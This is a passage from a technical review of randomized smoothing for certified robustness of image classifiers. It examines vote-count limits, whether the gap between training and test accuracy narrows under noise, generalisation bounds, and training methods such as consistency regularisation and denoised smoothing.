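For d = 0.1 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.52. A base classifier with a flat boundary halfway between the two inputs reaches this limit, so no tighter general limit exists. In terms of certified radii, the limit means that the radii of the two inputs cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because some point between the inputs would then have two guaranteed classes.

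When the share is this close to one half, prediction takes many votes. The following table gives the number of votes at which the prediction procedure is as likely to return an answer as to abstain, with the usual failure rate of 0.001.

| Distance between the inputs, as a multiple of σ | Largest share that both can have | Votes needed for an even chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 74 |
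| 0.5 | 60% | 280 |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 6,800 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 680,000 |

At a distance of 0.1σ, the procedure would abstain almost every time with 100 or 1,000 votes, and about a quarter of the time with 10,000. With the standard 100,000 votes, it would nearly always return an answer, but the certified radius could not exceed 0.05σ.

Having more than two inputs can make the vote even closer. For example, suppose three inputs lie at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a line, with σ = 1, and the middle one has a different label from the other two. The best base classifier assigns the middle input's class to an interval from about −0.67 to 0.67 and the other class to everything outside it. Each input then gets only 50.1% of its votes for the correct class, and an even chance of an answer requires about 2.4 million votes. Each further alternation of labels at the same spacing multiplies the margin by roughly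 another factor of d/σ. A smoothed classifier can represent such labellings in theory, but revealing them would take an impractical number of votes.

With three classes, close inputs cause a different problem, because certification requires an outright majority. Suppose three inputs, each from a different class, are all within 0.67σ of each other. If each had a majority for its own class, then by the Lipschitz property each of the other two classes would get more than a quarter of the votes at that input, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The vote could still return the correct class at all three inputs, but certification would abstain on at least one.

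### Do photographs lie close enough for this to matter?

Photographs are usually too far apart for these limits to explain the accuracy loss. Suppose again that all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are at least 10 apart, and let the base classifier return the label of the closest training image. A noisy copy of an image ends up closer to a given other image only if the noise moves it at least 5 units in that direction. At σ = 1.00, the probability of this is about one in 3.5 million. Summed over all the other images, the probability that the copy ends up closer to any of them is at most 1.4%. The correct label therefore wins at least 98.6% of the votes on every training image, however the images are labelled, with a certified radius of about 2.2.

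In contrast, the noise-trained network of Cohen and colleagues correctly classifies only 47% of test images at this noise level. A smoothed classifier can fit the training labels with wide margins. It is harder to find a base classifier that also classifies new images correctly under noise, and copying the label of the closest training image does not achieve that. The limits do still apply to close pairs with different labels, which real data can contain, for instance when someone has mislabelled a near-duplicate.

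Close votes are still common in practice, as the high abstention rate on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00 shows. The noise level is not the only cause, because changing the base classifier can reduce abstention. Salman and colleagues trained the same kind of network on noisy copies of images they had first altered to mislead the vote. For radii of 2.0 and above, their classifier abstained on 13.2% of images, compared with 29.5% for the original. Both must have used σ = 1.00, since no other noise level in either set of experiments can certify such radii with 100,000 votes. Pretraining the network on other images lowered the rate further, to 10.4%.

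A different base classifier avoided more than half of the original abstentions under the same noise, so those abstentions came from the original base classifier. The accuracy gain may be smaller than the drop in abstentions, because the new classifier may have a clear majority for the wrong class on some images it no longer abstains on.

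## Does the gap between training and test accuracy narrow?

Gao and colleagues report that the gap narrows as the noise level rises, on all four image data sets they tested. Theirs appears to be the only study designed to measure this. They plot the accuracies without giving the values, so we don't know how much the gap narrows.

### The measurements on four data sets

For each noise level, Gao and colleagues trained a base classifier on images with that level of noise and smoothed it with the same level. They then measured the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy on the training and test images, with 10,000 votes per image.

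| Data set | Training images | Test images | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | small convolutional network, 4 layers |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | residual network, 110 layers |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 12,630 | residual network, 20 layers |
| ImageNet | 1,232,167 | 49,000 | residual network, 50 layers |

Both accuracies fall as the noise increases, but training accuracy falls faster, so the gap narrows. Differences in model size cannot explain this, because within each data set the network had the same design at every noise level. On at least one data set, test accuracy ends up above training accuracy. This can easily happen once the gap is close to zero, because the test images may be slightly easier than the training images.

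On some of these data sets, the gap was small to begin with. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed the test error rate. Undefended networks classify about 99% of MNIST test images correctly, so their gap is at most about 1 point. Mohapatra and colleagues report class accuracies for Cohen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network that imply an overall accuracy of 89–91%, somewhat below the 94% typical of its design. Its gap is at most 11 points.

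If the gap starts at 11 points and only narrows, training accuracy is at most 11 points above test accuracy. Gao and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 network and training settings as Cohen and colleagues, so adding 11 points to Cohen and colleagues' test accuracies gives a rough ceiling for training accuracy at each noise level.

| Noise level σ | Clean test accuracy | Highest training accuracy consistent with a gap of 11 points |
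|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 77% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 58% |

At σ = 1.00, the smoothed classifier would have to misclassify about 42% of its training images. The true ceiling may be several points higher under heavy noise, because these test accuracies come from the certification procedure, which abstains more often than the prediction procedure that Gao and colleagues used.

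The gap has the most room to narrow on ImageNet, where an undefended network of this design has a test accuracy of about 76%. But the ImageNet measurement is also the hardest to interpret. Cohen and colleagues released networks for only three noise levels besides zero.

The two ImageNet figures in the table add up to 1,281,167, exactly the number of images in the standard training set. The standard validation set is separate and has 50,000 images. This suggests that the 49,000 test images came from the standard training set, on which the released networks had presumably been trained. If so, there should be hardly any gap at any noise level. But Gao and colleagues report a gap that narrows, so they may have used the standard validation set and described the split incorrectly.

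They are also unlikely to have tested every ImageNet training image, because at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, 10,000 votes on each of 1.2 million images would take about five months of computing per noise level. The paper does not mention using a smaller sample. With 500 training and 500 test images, for example, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points, enough to hide a modest narrowing or create the appearance of one.

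### Random labels

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues labelled every MNIST training and test image with a random digit. They trained the four-layer network on noisy copies of the images for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. To make memorising easier, they left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They repeated the procedure 30 times with new labels.

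Without noise, the network reached 100% training accuracy in every trial, and its loss was low after a few epochs. With noise, the loss stayed higher and training accuracy fell consistently as σ rose. Test accuracy stayed near 10% throughout. No method can be expected to do better, because the test labels are unrelated to the images.

The design of this experiment fixes test accuracy at about 10%, so the gap starts at 90 points and can narrow only if training accuracy falls. The result is good evidence that noise training makes it harder for a network to memorise labels, and the 30 trials rule out a lucky choice of labels as the cause. But because test accuracy is fixed, the result cannot show any benefit for new images.

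Gao and colleagues also tested each noise-trained network with and without the vote. Voting narrowed the gap further by lowering training accuracy. A likely reason is that the network predicts a memorised label only in a small region around its image, and many noisy copies fall outside that region, where the network predicts the labels of other images.

They attribute the narrowing to noise training rather than to the vote. However, the random-label experiment doesn't include a network trained without noise and then smoothed, which would separate the two effects. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, such a classifier has a test accuracy of 7–14%. Its training accuracy is probably almost as low, because a network that assigns nearly all noisy images to one class will do so for training images too. The vote can therefore close the gap without noise training, by making the classifier nearly useless on both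 sets.

### Did the networks train for long enough?

Gao and colleagues interpret the falling training accuracy on random labels as support for their theorem that smoothing makes some labellings impossible. Ending training too early would also lower training accuracy. A network trained with noise is given a different noisy copy of each image in every epoch, so it probably needs more training to fit the labels than one trained on the same clean images each time.

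The 200 epochs involved less training than they would have at a constant learning rate, because the rate, which sets the size of each change to the network's weights, started at 0.01 and fell by 5% after every epoch. The rates for the whole run add up to the same total as about 20 epochs at the initial rate, and about 95% of that total comes from the first 60 epochs. The training loss would level off after that even if the network could still have improved, so a flat loss curve would not show that the network had reached its limit.

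The same concern applies to two of the data sets with real labels. On MNIST, the learning rate fell by 30% after each epoch, so a run of any length amounts to no more than about 3.3 epochs at the initial rate. On GTSRB, it fell by 10% after each epoch, which raises that limit to 10 epochs. These schedules may be long enough for clean images but too short for very noisy ones.

Using the same training schedule at every noise level makes the comparison simple but does not separate the effect of the noise from that of incomplete training. That would require training networks for different lengths of time at the same noise level. If longer training raised training accuracy more than test accuracy, part of the narrowing would come from the schedule.

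### Accuracy on noisy copies can give a different gap

The gap between a smoothed classifier's training and test accuracy can be much larger or much smaller than the difference between the noisy training accuracy reported during noise training and the noisy test accuracy. Two invented examples show this, both with two classes and an unlimited number of votes.

| | Noisy accuracy, training / test | Gap | Smoothed accuracy, training / test | Gap |
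|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 60% / 56% | 4 points | 100% / 80% | 20 points |
| Example B | 95% / 60% | 35 points | 100% / 100% | 0 points |

In example A, the base classifier is right on 60% of the noisy copies of every training image. It is also right on 60% of the copies for four-fifths of the test images, but on only 40% for the rest. The vote widens the gap between training and test accuracy from 4 points to 20. In example B, the base classifier is right on 95% of the copies of each training image and 60% of the copies of each test image. The right class has a majority for every image, so the vote reduces the gap from 35 points to zero.

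Published comparisons sometimes mix these measures. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) plots certified accuracy against training accuracy on noisy copies of the images, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both fall as σ rises. The difference between them is not a generalisation gap, because certified accuracy describes the smoothed classifier and training accuracy describes the base classifier.

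The word "generalisation" can also mislead. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* uses it to mean how well a classifier copes with noisy inputs, and reports certified accuracy only for test images. Measuring the gap in certified accuracy would require comparing training and test images at the same radius. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison, so it is unknown whether that gap narrows too.

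### Is there an independent replication?

The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who mainly study smoothing with non-Gaussian noise. An appendix plots the clean training and test accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers across a range of noise levels, for three kinds of network trained on noisy images: a wide residual network, AlexNet (an older convolutional design) and a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Training and test accuracy appear in separate panels, and the paper neither gives the values nor discusses the gap, so readers can't use it to check Gao and colleagues' claim precisely.

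Training accuracy does not depend on σ alone. Yang and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, and uniform noise, which has a fixed maximum. At the same σ, a fully connected network had the same accuracy with all three. AlexNet was much more accurate with uniform noise on both training and test images, and a wide residual network gained even more.

To find out why, they treated either the noise or the images as lists of 3,072 numbers and applied a fixed rotation to them. Uniform noise kept part of its advantage when they rotated the images but lost all of it when they rotated the noise. The advantage probably vanished because rotation turns each noise value into a weighted sum of thousands of independent values, which is close to Gaussian. Yang and colleagues conclude that training accuracy depends on how well the noise suits the network and the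 images. The gap at a given σ may therefore also differ between networks and types of noise, but the four combinations that Gao and colleagues tested all used Gaussian noise.

Extra training data provide an indirect check, because they usually narrow the gap and so should help less if heavy noise has already closed it. Yang and colleagues added 500,000 images, labeled by another network, to the CIFAR-10 training set. The table compares certified accuracy with and without these images under uniform noise, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

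| Certified radius | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 54% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 48% |
| 2.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 3.0 | 39% | 38% |
| 3.5 | 35% | 34% |
| 4.0 | 28% | 31% |

Larger radii require more noise, because uniform noise of level σ cannot certify a radius above 1.73σ. A radius of 4.0 therefore needs σ of at least 2.3. If more noise narrows the gap, extra data should help less at larger radii. Its benefit does shrink and then disappear up to a radius of 3.5, but it returns at 4.0. Each entry is also the best result over several noise levels, and some of the added labels must be wrong, so this is weak evidence either way.

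Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, argue that noise training can itself cause overfitting. Some noisy copies are so hard to recognise that a network can fit them only by memorising the noise, and this may make it less accurate on new images. Their method estimates the network's accuracy on noisy copies of each image. If the accuracy is about 60%, the method trains on roughly the easiest 60% of the copies and ignores the rest. If the network already classifies every copy correctly, the method also searches for the most damaging noise.

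Jeong and colleagues report that their method achieves higher certified robustness than earlier training methods and that both of its parts contribute. This suggests that ordinary noise training leaves some avoidable error, but it does not prove that overfitting causes this error. Ignoring the hardest copies also reduces the loss's heavy penalty for confident mistakes, which could improve the vote without changing how much the network memorises. Comparing training and test accuracy could help separate the two explanations, but Jeong and colleagues base their argument on test results.

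Pal and Sulam cite Gao and colleagues for the loss of accuracy but do not test the gap either. They assume perfect learning, which removes the errors that come from a finite training set.

The evidence for narrowing therefore comes from one study with no published replication. Gao and colleagues released it in March 2020, and the paper lists no journal or conference. They do not report repeated training runs for the four data sets, so we cannot tell how much the gap varies between runs. This matters much more for a fall of 1 or 2 points than for one of 20. The four data sets agree, so the overall direction is probably right for networks trained in the usual way, but this does not establish that the gap narrows at every step or how fast it narrows.

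### Must the gap narrow?

The gap almost has to narrow under extremely heavy noise. Yang and colleagues point out that arbitrarily wide noise makes a smoothed classifier roughly constant. CIFAR-10's training and test sets each have the same number of images in every class, so a classifier that always returns the same class is right on exactly 10% of both, and the gap is zero. Gao and colleagues chose noise levels that show the "complete behavior" of smoothing, so part of the narrowing in their plots may come from levels at which the classifier is nearly constant.

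At commonly used noise levels, a smoothed classifier can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. One example uses a base classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. If all CIFAR-10 training images are at least 10 apart, its smoothed version still has 100% training accuracy at σ = 1.00. Nearest-neighbour methods of this kind label well under half of test images correctly, so the gap would probably exceed 50 points, while the undefended network's gap could be at most 11 points. Whether the gap narrows at these noise levels depends on which base classifier the training produces.

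## Does a narrower gap mean that the classifier generalises better?

Suppose an undefended network classifies 100% of its training images and 92% of its test images correctly, and smoothing reduces these figures to 70% and 66%. The gap halves, from 8 points to 4, so training accuracy is a better estimate of test accuracy, but the classifier is now wrong on 34% of new images instead of 8%.

Gao and colleagues treat it as a result in itself that training accuracy is "more indicative" of test accuracy after noise training. This has limited practical value, because anyone with labelled test images can measure test accuracy directly.

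A gap can also halve without any change in what the network has learnt. If the network in the example gave no answer for a random half of all images, its training and test accuracies would fall from 100% and 92% to 50% and 46%, again with a gap of 4 points. Anything that removes the same share of correct answers from both sets shrinks the gap by that share. Heavy noise may have partly this effect, since it can make images from either set unrecognisable. Losing 30% of the correct answers at random would reduce the accuracies from 100% and 92% to 70% and 64.4%, a gap of 5.6 points. Only the remaining 1.6 points of narrowing in the first example need another explanation.

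### Very heavy noise removes the gap

The Lipschitz property of the vote limits how much two images can differ in their vote shares. For two inputs a distance s apart, the shares of any class differ by at most

2Φ(s/2σ) − 1.

No two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, because they lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and 3,072 dimensions. At σ = 1.00, the smoothed probability of a class can differ by practically 100 percentage points between two images that far apart. At σ = 100 it can differ by at most 22 points, and at σ = 1,000 by at most 2.2 points. If one class leads every other by more than 4.4 points on a single image at σ = 1,000, it therefore wins on every image, so training and test accuracy are both at chance and the gap is close to zero.

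For a fixed base classifier, very heavy noise tends to lead to this result, but not always. With unlimited votes, a flat boundary between two classes stays in place at any noise level. But at σ = 100, an image at distance 1 from the boundary gets only 50.4% of the votes, and a prediction procedure using 10,000 votes would abstain on it more than 99% of the time. Since abstentions count as errors, the gap would again nearly vanish.

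### Does a smaller class need fewer training images?

Gao and colleagues argue that noise has a benefit to set against its cost. By reducing the number of realisable labellings, it should make the best remaining classifier easier to find with a limited training set. They rely on a textbook bound for a finite hypothesis class H. If some classifier in H makes no errors, a learner that fits its training data perfectly will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of at most η once the number of training examples reaches

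ln(|H|/δ) / η.

A smaller class lowers this number, but only through the logarithm of its size. With 50,000 training inputs and two classes there are 2^50,000 labellings, which has a natural logarithm of about 34,700. The bound then allows an error of 69%, which is worse than random guessing. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the logarithm would have to fall to about 5,000. The class could then contain fewer than one in 10^12,880 of the possible labellings, about as many as if the learner could choose only 7,200 of the 50,000 labels freely.

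The theorem on critical noise guarantees the loss of a single labelling, which leaves the logarithm unchanged for any practical purpose. Losing half of all labellings would lower it by 0.7. If all 50,000 inputs were equally far apart, even unlimited noise would lower it by less than 6, because every labelling with two equally large classes survives. (With 49,999 inputs the classes cannot be equal, and sufficiently heavy noise leaves only the two constant labellings. A learner needs very few examples to choose between those, but neither is of any use.)

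Real images are not equally far apart, and the argument could work if they form clusters. If the images formed 7,200 tight groups and the noise forced the classifier to give each group a single label, the logarithm of the number of realisable labellings would fall to about 5,000. This would help if the images in each group belonged to the same class, because the noise would then exclude mostly wrong labellings. MNIST digits may form such groups, but Gao and colleagues do not count the realisable labellings of any real data set.

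The bound also assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors, so it does not apply once noise has made the correct labelling impossible. The textbook's version for that case requires many more examples. With 50,000 examples, it guarantees a result within 10 points of the best classifier only if the logarithm is below about 250. Both versions give a sufficient number of examples, but a learner may need fewer, so a lower value does not prove that learning has become easier.

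Even a strong version of the bound would not apply to new photographs, because Gao and colleagues draw both the learner's examples and the test points from the same fixed set of inputs. A learner that draws 50,000 times from 50,000 inputs sees about 63% of them at least once. Memorising those labels is enough to limit its error to 37%, well below the 69% that the bound allows, but it would not help the learner classify photographs outside the set.

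### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Another argument for a real benefit starts from what noise training does to the learnt function. Take a linear function w·x, trained with squared error to predict a number y. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise in the input gives

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The extra term penalises large weights, which make the output sensitive to small changes in the input. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that a small amount of noise has a similar effect on neural networks, where the penalty is approximately σ² times the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. Such penalties, known as regularisation, can reduce test error by preventing a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set.

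An example with one weight shows both the benefit and its limit. Let every input be +1 or −1, and let y equal the input plus a random measurement error, so the correct weight is 1. Suppose ordinary training estimates the weight with a variance of 0.25. Training with noise divides this estimate by 1 + σ², so it varies less between training sets, but its average falls below 1. The table shows the expected gap between test and training error, and how much the expected test error exceeds that of the correct weight.

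| Training noise σ | Gap | Excess test error | Excess test error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

As σ rises from 0 to 0.5, both the gap and the test error fall. From 0.5 to 1.0, the gap keeps falling, but the test error rises above its value at σ = 0. A narrower gap alone therefore doesn't show that the test error has fallen. With ten times the data, the estimate varies little even without noise, so both noise levels raise the test error, and the best noise level drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. Averaging the predictions over noisy copies would change none of these figures, because the function is linear.

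The noise used to smooth image classifiers is usually far too large for Bishop's approximation to hold, because the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the network's output on such noisy copies. If some noise level improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, it is probably below 0.12, the lowest level that Cohen and colleagues used, because even that level lowered accuracy.

Gao and colleagues say that their critical threshold explains why training with Gaussian noise sometimes improved accuracy in earlier work. Their theorem gives no reason for an improvement, however, because every labelling remains realisable below the threshold. The noise also acts as a penalty on sensitivity, which could explain the improvement.

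Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger penalty in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by replacing noise training with stability training. The stability training loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus six times a measure of how much the predicted class probabilities change under noise. With a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this made the network less sensitive to noise, raising certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13 points, but lowered accuracy on clean test images by about 3 points.

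Adding noise to a network's weights is a different method, though it is sometimes also called "randomized smoothing". *DPlis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) averages the training loss over Gaussian noise added to the weights to improve differentially private training, which protects individual records by adding noise to each update of the weights. The paper reports accuracy improvements of 1 to 6% on image data, but its method does not take a vote over noisy inputs and gives no certified radius.

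The linear example shows why a benefit from one kind of noise need not carry over to the other. Adding noise Δ to the weights gives

E[((w + Δ)·x − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖x‖².

Here the extra term does not depend on w, so training gives the same weights as it would without noise. Noise in the input, by contrast, makes the weights smaller.

### A generalisation bound for smoothed classifiers

Jin and colleagues derived a bound on a smoothed classifier's error on new images from its worst class. They used the PAC-Bayesian method, which compares a distribution of network weights chosen before training with one centred on the trained weights. The further training moves the weights, the larger the gap the bound allows between error on the training data and error on new data.

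Their bound is the sum of two terms:

1. The first comes from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the smoothed classifier mistakes each class for each other class on the training images. The term is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix times a constant, which was close to 1 in their simulations. The matrix applies a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, because on each noisy copy the correct class must lead by at least a chosen margin γ in the network's output scores.
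2. The second is the allowance for new data. It falls as the smallest class gains training images and as γ increases. It rises with the depth and width of the network and with the size of its weights.

The noise level σ does not appear in the second term of the bound, so the bound gives no direct reason for the gap to narrow as σ rises. Training with noise could still lower that term if it led to smaller weights.

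The proof also assumes that, with a probability of at least one half, input noise changes every output of the network by less than γ/8, whatever the input. Jin and colleagues choose the noise in the weights to meet a matching condition, but they simply assume the condition on input noise. Heavy noise makes that condition hard to meet. A larger γ relaxes it but counts more training images as errors. The bound is therefore most plausible when noise hardly changes the outputs, which is also when smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly.

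Jin and colleagues do not calculate the bound for an actual network, but a small example gives an idea of its size. The example network has three layers of 100 units, and its weight matrices never lengthen a vector. It is trained on ten classes of 5,000 images each, none with a Euclidean length above 30. The second term is at least 168/γ, even without a constant far greater than 1 that the published formula omits. The lead of one class over another cannot exceed 42, so with a larger γ every training image would count as an error. The second term is therefore at least 4, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. Rescaling the weights does not help, because the term and the largest possible lead change in proportion.

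The bound was still a useful source of ideas for training. Jin and colleagues added a penalty on the largest eigenvalue and fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.50. Worst-class certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 14% to 20%, while overall certified accuracy hardly changed. The increase amounts to three more images out of 50, which is too few to establish the size of the improvement. Jin and colleagues also did not measure the gap in this experiment.

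### Do more training images help?

Training on more images tests for estimation error without relying on the gap. If a smoothed classifier is already almost as good as any in its hypothesis class, the extra images cannot make it much more accurate.

Carmon and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. They selected 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 comes from, and excluded near-duplicates of the test images. They labelled the photographs using an ordinary network with 96% test accuracy. They then trained a wide residual network with stability training, with and without the extra images, and certified the smoothed classifiers using 10,000 votes per image.

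| | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Smoothed classifier, clean accuracy | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Smoothed classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.435 | 58.6% | 63.8% |

Both smoothed classifiers use the same network design and the same noise, so they belong to the same hypothesis class. The best classifier in that class therefore has an error of at most about 19.3%, and the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone has an estimation error of at least 2.8 points. The estimation error may be higher because the extra data were imperfect. For example, many of the images labelled as frogs or deer show something else.

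With extra data, the difference in clean accuracy between the ordinary network and the smoothed classifier fell only from 18.1 points to 15.7. The remaining loss in accuracy could come from the limits of the hypothesis class, the training method, or estimation error that still more data would reduce.

The smoothed classifier gained seven times as many points from the extra images as the ordinary network did, but this does not show that smoothing increases estimation error. The ordinary network had few errors left to correct, and the extra images removed 10% of them, compared with 13% of the smoothed classifier's errors. The ordinary network also learnt from the labels of a network of the same design, while the smoothed classifier learnt from a teacher much more accurate than itself.

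Longer training is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The run with extra images took eight times as many steps as the baseline, but when Carmon and colleagues trained the baseline for two or four times as long and tested it on a tenth of the test images, they saw no improvement. They also report that the baseline did not overfit, whereas adversarial training on the same 50,000 images did. More data could therefore still help a classifier that showed no visible overfitting.

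Both the content and the labels of the extra images mattered. Cutout and AutoAugment, which make altered copies of existing training images, improved ordinary training but made essentially no difference to the smoothed classifier. With a smaller network, adding 500,000 images, at most a fifth of them relevant, made the smoothed classifier worse than adding none. The gain was also much smaller when Carmon and colleagues used the extra images without labels, only to penalise sensitivity to noise, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from the penalty.

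Each additional image also helped less as the dataset grew. The first 100,000 images brought about half the gain of the full 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that this trend is hard to interpret because the training settings were difficult to tune.

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), by contrast, the gap narrowed as test results improved. The paper studies networks with deterministic certificates, which do not rely on a vote over noisy copies of the input. Adding one million or more images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set removed most of the gap between training and test accuracy, and certified accuracy rose by up to 5.28 points. The networks that started with the largest gaps gained the most, so in this setting the gap was a good indicator of where more data would help.

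Even with the gap closed, the best certified accuracy was only 41.78% against attacks that change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. As the gap shrank, removing dropout and other regularisation improved the results further, as one would expect if the networks' main problem had become fitting the task at all. This suggests that a small gap under heavy smoothing may mean that the classifier has too little freedom, or too little information in its noisy inputs, rather than that it has learnt well.

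It is still unclear whether extra data help less as noise increases. Carmon and colleagues tested smoothing only at σ = 0.25. Yang and colleagues' results for heavier noise mix several noise levels. Jin and colleagues used a Tiny-ImageNet network trained on 50 million generated images but did not compare it with one trained on the original images alone. A direct test would repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment at σ = 0.50 and 1.00 and report clean accuracy on both training and test images. If noise lowers estimation error, the gain from the same extra images should shrink as σ rises.

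## How much of the accuracy loss can be avoided?

If a remedy raises clean accuracy without changing σ, the part of the accuracy loss it recovers was avoidable at that noise level. The type of remedy helps identify what caused the loss. A gain from a new training objective suggests that ordinary noise training was a cause, and a gain from a better base classifier shows that the noisy images still contained information that the old classifier could not use.

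### Does better training recover clean accuracy?

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* adds a second term to the noise-training loss. Write F(x + δ) for the class probabilities that the network gives one noisy copy, and F̂(x) for their average over copies. The loss for an image x with label y is

E[ CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x)) ],

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The first term is ordinary noise training. The second is the sum of two quantities: the divergence between each copy's prediction and the average, and the entropy of the average. Lowering the divergence makes the copies agree, and lowering the entropy makes the average favour one class. Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate the term, which roughly doubles the training time.

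Only the first term uses the label, so the second rewards agreement on a wrong class as much as agreement on the right one. Suppose there are two classes, and the right one gets 60% of the votes on one image and 40% on another. Making each vote unanimous for the class already in the lead leaves clean accuracy at 50%. But at σ = 0.50 it raises the first image's certified radius from 0.13 to about 1.9, the largest value the sampling can certify. The method should therefore lengthen radii without correcting many predictions. The paper reports that a network trained on MNIST with λ = 40 often has the largest possible certified radius for every input, even though its accuracy has fallen to chance.

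The confidence-aware method of Jeong and colleagues ignores the hardest noisy copies of each training image. Of four copies, it trains on the K with the smallest loss. K is at least one and is drawn from a binomial distribution whose success rate is the share of copies classified correctly. If K is four, the method adds a worst-case term to the loss. To compute this term, it shifts each noise vector within a small ball to move the prediction as far as possible from a target, then uses the copy whose prediction ends up farthest away. The target is the smoothed prediction of a network trained with noise in the ordinary way, so ambiguous images have targets with less than full confidence.

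Jeong and colleagues compared both methods with plain noise training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at the stated radius.

| Data set and σ | Radius | Noise training | With consistency term | Confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 76.6% / 42.2% | 75.8% / 58.1% | 76.3% / 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 1.0 | 65.7% / 22.0% | 64.3% / 36.2% | 62.3% / 38.5% |
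| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 1.0 | 47.1% / 22.1% | 46.3% / 30.0% | 43.2% / 31.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 2.0 | 44% / 19% | 41% / 24% | 44% / 27% |

Both methods raise certified accuracy by 5 to 17 points, but neither recovers clean accuracy in any row. Increasing the weight λ on the consistency term worsens this tradeoff. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, doubling λ from 10 to 20 lowered clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.0% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 36.4% to 37.8%.

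If fitting unrecognisable copies were a main cause of the accuracy loss, ignoring them should have raised clean accuracy. The confidence-aware results show no such increase, but they do not isolate the effect of ignoring these copies. The training objective also includes a worst-case term, and increasing its weight lowers clean accuracy in Jeong and colleagues' experiments.

Two other training methods did recover some clean accuracy. MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, maximises a differentiable approximation of the certified radius. It reached 79.5% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, about 3 points more than plain noise training. At σ = 1.00, one version of Salman and colleagues' adversarial training reached 50.2%, also a gain of 3 points. But MACER was less accurate than plain noise training at σ = 1.00, with 41.4%, and adversarial training was less accurate at σ = 0.25, with 73.4%.

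Published comparisons may understate how much accuracy training can recover, because researchers usually choose settings by average certified radius, which gives little weight to clean accuracy. At σ = 1.00, the adversarially trained network that Jeong and colleagues selected this way has a clean accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 50.2% for the other version.

### Using better training to reduce the noise

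A defender usually chooses a radius to protect, then picks a noise level σ to suit it. Better training can preserve clean accuracy indirectly, by letting the defender protect the same radius with less noise.

At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, plain noise training does best with σ = 0.50, reaching 32.5% certified accuracy and 65.7% clean accuracy. With σ = 0.25, MACER raises these to 40.6% and 79.5%, and the confidence-aware method raises them to 48.2% and 76.3%. An undefended network has 94% clean accuracy, so MACER loses about half as much clean accuracy as plain noise training.

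The same substitution works at radius 1.5. Plain training does best at σ = 1.00, with 13.3% certified accuracy and 47.1% clean accuracy. The confidence-aware method at σ = 0.50 reaches 27.1% certified accuracy and 62.3% clean accuracy, which avoids about a third of the loss in clean accuracy. The sampling ceiling limits how far a defender can lower σ, since σ = 0.25 cannot certify any radius above about 0.95 with 100,000 votes.

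### Removing the noise before classifying

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The two networks together form the base classifier, and the guarantee still holds because the base classifier can be any function of the noisy image. They trained the denoiser either to reproduce the clean image (squared error) or to make the classifier give the same answer as it does on the clean image (stability loss). The stability loss worked better.

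Denoised smoothing was meant to spare owners from retraining their classifiers, and it was no more accurate than noise training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. Denoised smoothing has a clean accuracy of 72% and a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.25, compared with 75% and 61% for noise training.

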